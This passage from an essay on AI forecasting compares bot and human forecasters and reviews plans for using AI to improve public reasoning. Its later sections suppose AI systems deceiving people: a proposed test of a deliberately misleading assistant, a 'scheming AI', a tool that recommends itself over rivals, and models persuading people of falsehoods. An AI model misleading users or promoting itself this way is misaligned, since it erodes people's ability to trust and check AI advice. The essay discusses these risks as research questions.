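| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes/no question, a gap of 20 points is roughly the difference between giving 60% and 49% to what happened, while a gap of 0.26 is the difference between 60% and 59.8%. The summer result is a statistical tie, meaning the data can't show which team was better (p = 0.935), though the two may still differ a little. In the spring, when the lead was similarly small, Metaculus reported a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the bots' score over 99 questions.

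In the summer, four of the ten pro forecasters each still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Choosing good bots also mattered a great deal, because a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Other comparisons support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* argued for parity in July 2026, using a separate benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing new models with human forecasts collected in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. It doesn't apply to FutureEval, where both teams answer the same questions in the same season. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, people took the top two places and a bot came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described this result as a "statistical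 dead heat".

Turan bet in 2024 that a simple bot would finish in the top three or five of the bot tournament. He was right for about a year. Metaculus enters its own plain bots, which combine a news search with one standard prompt. They came fourth in the first tournament, won the one in early 2025 and came second in the next. In spring 2026, none of them made the top ten.

In the same interview, Turan said that bots beating the community prediction would not by itself make the world better. Turan was excited that a bot can explain its reasoning for a few cents, but worried that the explanation would look right, be wrong, and be too hard to check. FutureEval scores accuracy, so its results don't resolve that worry.

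### People working with bots

Turan's boldest prediction was that a bot in the hands of a team of human forecasters "will just kill it", though Turan admitted having no data for this. Labenz described an experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues that gave people an AI assistant. Their forecasts improved, and even a deliberately biased assistant helped, though by less. The experiment shows that people forecast better with AI than without it, but not that they forecast better than AI alone, a question that was easy to overlook when bots were 10 or 20 points behind.

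FutureEval's main comparison has no mixed team, and pros may use language models in their own research, so the prediction remains largely untested there. The spring results allow a rough calculation for the simplest kind of teamwork, averaging the two teams' probabilities. Under a log score, the averaged forecast can't do worse than the midpoint between the teams' scores. Judging by how much those scores differed from question to question, the averaged forecast would have beaten the midpoint by only about half a point, which would have put it about level with the pros alone.

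So averaging is not enough to "kill it". Collaboration might achieve more, for example if a person notices that the bot has misread a question or the bot finds a report that the person missed. Turan's prediction is still plausible, but the human now has to add something that a good bot lacks.

### The Labor Automation Forecasting Hub

Metaculus's most developed attempt at useful forecasts is a public site about AI and American jobs. Metaculus launched it in April 2026 with Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation, for policymakers, educators, employers and people planning careers. The site comes close to Turan's idea of a set of questions around one subject. Five professional forecasters publish their reasoning there.

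Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* summarised the first round of forecasts in spring 2026. Forecasters expected US employment to fall by about 3% by 2035, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that it will grow by about 3% over the next decade. The forecasters expected the most vulnerable occupations to shrink by 17.2% and the least vulnerable to grow by 4.6%. This gap is partly due to how the site defines the two groups, as the three occupations with the worst forecasts and the three with the best.

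The forecasts change continuously. The current text of Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* still describes a decline in employment by 2035, higher median wages, a working week about two hours shorter, and an unemployment rate for new graduates nearly double that of 2025. These are medians from fairly small groups; a typical question has 27 human forecasters, according to Metaculus' statistics page. Nobody can score the 2035 forecasts for years, and Metaculus warns that they extend further ahead than its usual questions.

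The problem with conditional forecasts also affects the Hub. To find out how much of the expected decline is due to AI, Metaculus asks what would happen to employment if AI stopped improving at roughly its 2026 level. It has promised the results in a later update. But AI might stop improving because of a recession or a war, either of which would affect jobs directly. One pro forecaster begins a published answer by assuming "All else somehow being equal (never mind how)". This forecaster answered the causal question, which is what a policymaker wants to know, instead of the conditional one. Others may have answered the question as written, and a median of the two kinds of answer would be hard to interpret.

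The conditions Metaculus describes are about economic growth and AI progress, not actions a government might take. Yet one forecaster on the site names the policy response as a primary source of uncertainty. A governor deciding whether to pay for retraining can learn from the Hub that graduates may struggle, but not whether retraining would help them. Of Turan's three inputs, the Hub supplies a picture of where things are heading but not the likely outcomes of each action.

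There is also no evidence so far that the Hub has changed decisions, and Turan's own standard is whether a forecast helps someone choose. The Hub lists no budget, law or programme that anyone changed because of a forecast. It lists more than 30 people who gave advice, including staff of the OECD, the European Commission and several state education bodies, with a note that this does not imply endorsement. Eight months is a short time for a government to act, though, and some users may not have told Metaculus what they did.

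## The wider AI for epistemics discussion and its critics

Several other groups have plans for using AI to improve how societies reason. They agree with Turan that AI can do research and forecasting that nobody had time for, but they differ in how much they leave for people to do. Much of the most useful criticism comes from people inside the field. Other critics start from the danger. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, for example, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) warn that advances in AI threaten people's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. These critics address the approach rather than Turan specifically.

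### What other plans leave to people

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) in the same month as Turan's interview. The group expects AI to eventually take over most research, forecasting and communication, so the article focuses on how to make AI better at finding the truth relative to its other abilities. Forethought wants AI to improve faster at "understanding", such as forecasting and policy analysis, than at building new technology. It also wants norms that help people trust AI findings the right amount, for example by having independent groups measure how truthful popular models are.

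The most important users in this plan are AI companies and governments, because they will have the strongest models first and their mistakes could do the most harm. In the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, by contrast, Turan did not expect governments to adopt these methods from the top down, and looked to cities, labour unions and other membership organisations, where people could soon see whether the process had helped them. The Forethought article barely discusses public deliberation, though it suggests that AI could help people think about morality by showing what a principle would mean in practice.

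FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts for a dollar or two each, wants to build a large public body of linked forecasts. Its chief executive, Dan Schwarz, is a former chief technology officer of Metaculus. In *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a transcript from The Transcript Desk, Schwarz credits the idea to a co-founder, Lawrence Phillips. Each new forecast would draw on the earlier ones, and all of them would have to be consistent. Schwarz thinks the bots don't need to compete, because people need a reward for researching a question but an AI will do it when asked. He says the plan became practical in early 2026, when using more computing power on a broad research question began to produce better answers instead of just longer ones.

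This is close to Turan's Minitaculuses, where each question informs a larger one, but Turan wanted many more people, especially domain experts, to write the questions. Forethought's later plan, *Design sketches* (2026), describes "ambient superforecasting", in which someone types a question about the future as if into a search engine and gets an answer as good as a top forecaster's. That person still makes the decision, but can do so without talking to anyone else it affects.

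In *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, Goldhaber and Sourbut propose using AI to record where each claim came from, link it to the evidence, and track replies and counterarguments, so that a reader could follow a statistic in a news article back to the original data. The system would not issue a single verdict on what is true, because people weigh evidence differently. Goldhaber and Sourbut think people can agree on the state of a debate, including the best case for each position and its biggest weaknesses, without agreeing on the answer. In a related piece, *Some tools for collective epistemics*, Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut (2026) add that honesty might become an advantage if people could easily track who is trustworthy.

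This plan is the most like Turan's because it is also meant to contain disagreements instead of removing them. But it organises arguments about what is true, and has no step in which a community says what it wants or compares policies.

Turan gives people a larger role than any of these plans do. Turan said in 2024 that success would not be a world where "AIs are forecasting and humans are just watching", and wanted many people to help find the best questions, with bots giving them a starting point. At the time, people were also better forecasters than bots. Now that the best bots match Metaculus's pro forecasters, accuracy is a much weaker reason to keep people involved.

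Forecasting accuracy may still be a reason to involve humans when the future is very unlike the past. Schwarz described an excellent human forecaster who expects to lose to AI on ordinary near-term questions but to have a huge edge in a world that AI has transformed, where history is a poor guide. Schwarz thinks AI will catch up there too, but admits that this is hard to test. Otherwise, the case for human involvement depends on people choosing the questions, deciding what they want, and catching the AI's mistakes, which they can do only if they can follow its reasoning.

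### Reasoning that is too hard to check

Turan compares AI reasoning to legal documents, where someone who can't read the language has to defer to someone who can. Turan most fears that bots will reach conclusions among themselves and that people will rank those conclusions above anything they could work out on their own. Turan calls this a failure of epistemic security.

Turan replies that the same technology can make expert knowledge easier to understand. A model can explain a contract to someone who can't afford a lawyer, or write out its reasons for a forecast. But those reasons may not be the whole basis for the forecast. Schwarz points out that even the best human forecasters can't fully explain their judgements, much as a chess grandmaster sees a good move without knowing why, and expects the same of AI. A reader can check whether the facts in an explanation are true, but will find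 it much harder to check whether they justify a forecast of 70% rather than 50%.

Goldhaber and Sourbut's tracing system would help with the facts. They concede that most people usually wouldn't bother to trace a claim, but expect people's AI assistants to do it. That shifts part of the problem to the assistants, since readers would then defer to them. The system would still be an improvement, because a few sceptical people could expose a false citation that everyone else had missed.

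Forethought's 2024 article proposes a direct test using questions that resolve within a year. One group would try to get the best forecasts it can from an AI. Another group would make the AI as subtly misleading as possible, and the researchers would check whether people who took its advice noticed. If the advice led people to terrible forecasts, Forethought argues, we should assume that a scheming AI could also mislead us about the more distant future. Metaculus already has the questions, forecasters and scoring rules this test would need.

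The closest evidence is the experiment Labenz described, in which even a deliberately biased assistant improved people's forecasts. This is mildly reassuring, but an assistant with a fixed bias is much less of a threat than one trying to mislead a particular person.

How much this risk matters depends on the kind of question. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns of "epistemic misalignment", where a powerful tool steers people away from the truth without their noticing. It considers forecasting relatively safe, because events eventually show who was right, but makes an exception for very long-range forecasts. Turan's forecasts about policies that nobody adopts should also be treated as exceptions, since no event will settle them. People who come to trust bots on questions with clear answers could therefore go on trusting them on policy questions, where the bots' accuracy hasn't been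 shown.

Forethought warns of a related danger it calls "trust lock-in", in which an early tool becomes popular, recommends itself over its rivals, and is then hard to replace even if it is mediocre. It proposes making tools open enough for outsiders to inspect how they work and measure how they behave. It also warns that if the people most worried about lock-in hold back, they leave the early advantage to someone else.

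### Many forecasters with the same mistakes

A crowd's forecast is usually more accurate than its members' forecasts because their errors partly cancel out. The errors cancel less when the members all make the same ones, which could happen if hundreds of bots run on a few companies' models. Labenz raised this with Turan shortly after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Turan answered that "decentralization is key". Metaculus was about to make its software open source so that other groups could run their own versions and try different scoring methods. Turan said it would be a kind of success if someone else's AI ensemble became more reliable than Metaculus.

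In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes/no Metaculus questions whose answers were already known, to measure how similar the models' errors are. The error on each question is the model's probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three are in effect "a single oracle with noise", and contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among people.

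The figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because both models' errors contain the same outcome, *o*. Suppose two forecasters pick every probability at random between 0 and 1, without reading the question or talking to each other, and half of the events happen. The variance of *p* is 1/12 and the variance of *o* is 1/4, so each forecaster's error has a variance of 1/3. The covariance of their errors is 1/4, all of it from *o*. The correlation is therefore 1/4 divided by 1/3, or 0.75, even though their forecasts are unrelated. The comparison with people would be informative only if the earlier research had used the same measure on similar questions.

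Another of Spiro's results is better evidence of a shared flaw. All three models' forecasts were biased towards "yes", by an average of 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, so averaging them would still leave a bias of about 11 points. The models are old by late 2026 standards, so the size of the bias is probably out of date, but the result shows how averaging forecasts from several companies' models can preserve a mistake.

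Spiro also looked for signs that people had started to copy the models. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro compared the community prediction just before the launch with the one about three months later. The analysis allowed for the tendency of both people and models to move towards the right answer. For every 10 points between the crowd's original forecast and the models', the crowd moved about 0.2 points towards the models, which was not statistically significant. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, and it used later models as a stand-in for whatever people could have consulted in early 2023. It is therefore very weak evidence about whether people copy AI today.

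Decentralisation protects against an outage at one company and stops a single institution from choosing all the questions. But it does not change what the models learned, so a hundred independent sites that use the same three models will repeat those models' mistakes. Forethought's 2024 article suggests that groups with different politics could each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the results converge. Convergence would be good evidence against political bias by the developers, but weaker evidence of truth if all the groups trained on much the same internet text.

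Openly available models would at least let outsiders look for bias. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether such models were good enough yet, and whether people would trust them not to be subtly biased. The reply was that "we'll partly find out as we go".

A single hidden assumption can also spoil many forecasts. In 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable, and Schwarz combined 33 smaller forecasts to predict what would happen next. Nearly all of them assumed that Americans would regain access before foreigners, but everyone regained it at the same time. Labenz gave an older example from a consulting firm that had modelled financial risk for the American mortgage company Fannie Mae. The firm's spreadsheets showed how every cell depended on the others, but they were still badly wrong.

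These examples count against Turan's hope that people will correct a world model if they can inspect it, because they can still miss an assumption they all share. Schwarz, who remains optimistic about linking forecasts in this way, says Metaculus now has a tool for building causal graphs (diagrams of what affects what), but that the models on the site aren't "amazing" yet.

People could still improve accuracy here. A housing official may know that a shelter is about to close before any website reports it, and a critic whose job is to challenge assumptions may find the shared one.

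### Manipulation and private advantage

Turan's tools could be unusually helpful to a manipulator. A mediator needs a list of people's cruxes, and a dishonest campaign could use the same list to learn which false claims would change people's minds. If a report showed that shopkeepers would accept a bike lane as long as their sales held up, an opponent of the lane could circulate invented sales figures from another street.

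Conditional forecasts can serve the same purpose. Schwarz imagined Anthropic asking, during the dispute over Claude Fable, how likely a particular official was to relent within three days if it sent a certain letter. Schwarz had no evidence that anyone did this, but it is an obvious use, and a lobbyist could ask the same question about a city councillor.

The best reply is that AI might help truth more than falsehood. Forethought's 2024 article calls this "asymmetric persuasion" and cites the "web of lies" test, in which models of the time seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. One test of older models can't show that this will last, particularly if developers train models to be persuasive. The article also suggests checking whether people answer questions about a subject better or worse after discussing it with an AI, which would catch a model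 that misleads people without saying anything false.

Honest tools can still give their owners an unfair advantage. Forethought worries that whoever has the best ones could turn better information into money or political power, and use that to stay ahead. Metaculus has a small version of this problem. Turan said in 2024 that its pro forecasters also did paid work for federal agencies, retailers, hedge funds and think tanks, on questions the public site did not show. This is an ordinary way for a forecasting organisation to earn money, but it meant some of Metaculus's most useful forecasts went only to clients. Forethought would like governments, opposition parties and AI companies to get powerful tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another.

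The same work might also speed up AI development, because a benchmark that reveals a model's weaknesses gives developers something to train on. OpenAI and Anthropic both donated computing credits to Metaculus's first bot tournament, which Turan hoped would give early warning of what AI could do. Forethought suspects, without being confident, that better forecasting reduces the danger from new technology more than it increases it. The tournament was probably too small to make much difference to companies of that size, so the warning seems worth the risk.

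### Good forecasts that nobody uses

Schwarz once predicted that if large prediction markets covered the main political and economic questions, people would become wiser and governments would make better decisions. Such markets now exist, and Schwarz says the prediction "has basically been totally falsified". One explanation is that it is too soon to tell, because the markets have been making headlines for only about a year. Another is that most people use them to trade or gamble, and many of the AI systems that make money there do so by exploiting price differences or reacting quickly to news.

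This partly supports Turan, who argued in 2024 that accuracy was no longer the bottleneck. An official who consults a market sees a price but not the reasons behind it. But it is also a reason for caution about Turan's remedies. Schwarz had expected that making forecasts visible would be enough, and Turan similarly expects that making them useful will be enough. The Labor Automation Forecasting Hub publishes its reasons, but it isn't known to have changed any decisions either.

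Forethought's 2024 article predicts that AI forecasts will catch on more easily than human ones did, because people are used to scoring AI numerically, so no profession has to change its culture first, and because organisations that refuse to use AI will eventually fall behind. The second reason is convincing for companies, but less so for a city council, which doesn't go out of business when it ignores a good forecast.

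Goldhaber and Sourbut think distribution and uptake may be the biggest challenge, and say they have a long list of earlier projects that failed to achieve most of their aims. They would put the information into services people already use, such as Wikipedia and chatbots, instead of expecting the public to visit a new site. This seems more promising than building more websites like the Hub, at least for reaching ordinary voters.

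Politicians may also have reasons to avoid a forecast they expect to dislike. Forethought notes that people are more willing to support a new method before they know what results it will produce. A council could therefore agree, before commissioning any forecasts, to publish them and to explain any decision that goes against them.

Even then, knowing the truth may not be enough. Forethought's 2024 article estimates that an AI takeover would be less than half as likely if people could be relied on to have reasonable beliefs about the risk. That estimate assumes people who see the danger clearly will be able to avoid it, but the account of gradual disempowerment that Turan co-wrote gives reason to doubt this. Goldhaber and Sourbut are more cautious, and say that people need will, creativity and the means to coordinate as well as understanding. Schwarz expects artificial general intelligence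 to arrive before AI forecasting has made public life much wiser, and therefore wants to slow AI development.

### Losing the practice of judgement

If the tools do become popular, people may stop exercising the judgement that the tools were meant to improve. Forethought calls this "epistemic dependency", the gradual weakening of critical reasoning in people who rely on AI. In its 2024 article, Forethought adds that once AIs make the decisions that matter, people have less incentive to reason well because their mistakes harm them less.

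Much of the value of forecasting may come from doing it. Schwarz says that writing down predictions and studying the ones that failed makes people humbler and more open-minded. Someone who gets a probability from a bot misses that practice.

Turan, whose thesis opened with a quotation about the Turing test from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, has long had this concern. Lanier's point was that a machine may seem like a person because we have lowered our idea of what a person is. Turan's answer is to use bots as a starting point so that people can reach a careful forecast sooner. But people tend to stay close to the first number they see. Turan recognises this problem with the community prediction, and says forecasters should do their own research before looking at it.

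The same rule would make sense for bots. Nobody can research thousands of questions before reading the AI's answers, so people would have to apply the rule only to the few questions that decide the matter. Before voting on a bike lane, for example, councillors could each write down what they expect to happen to injuries and shop takings, and why, and only then open the bot's forecast.
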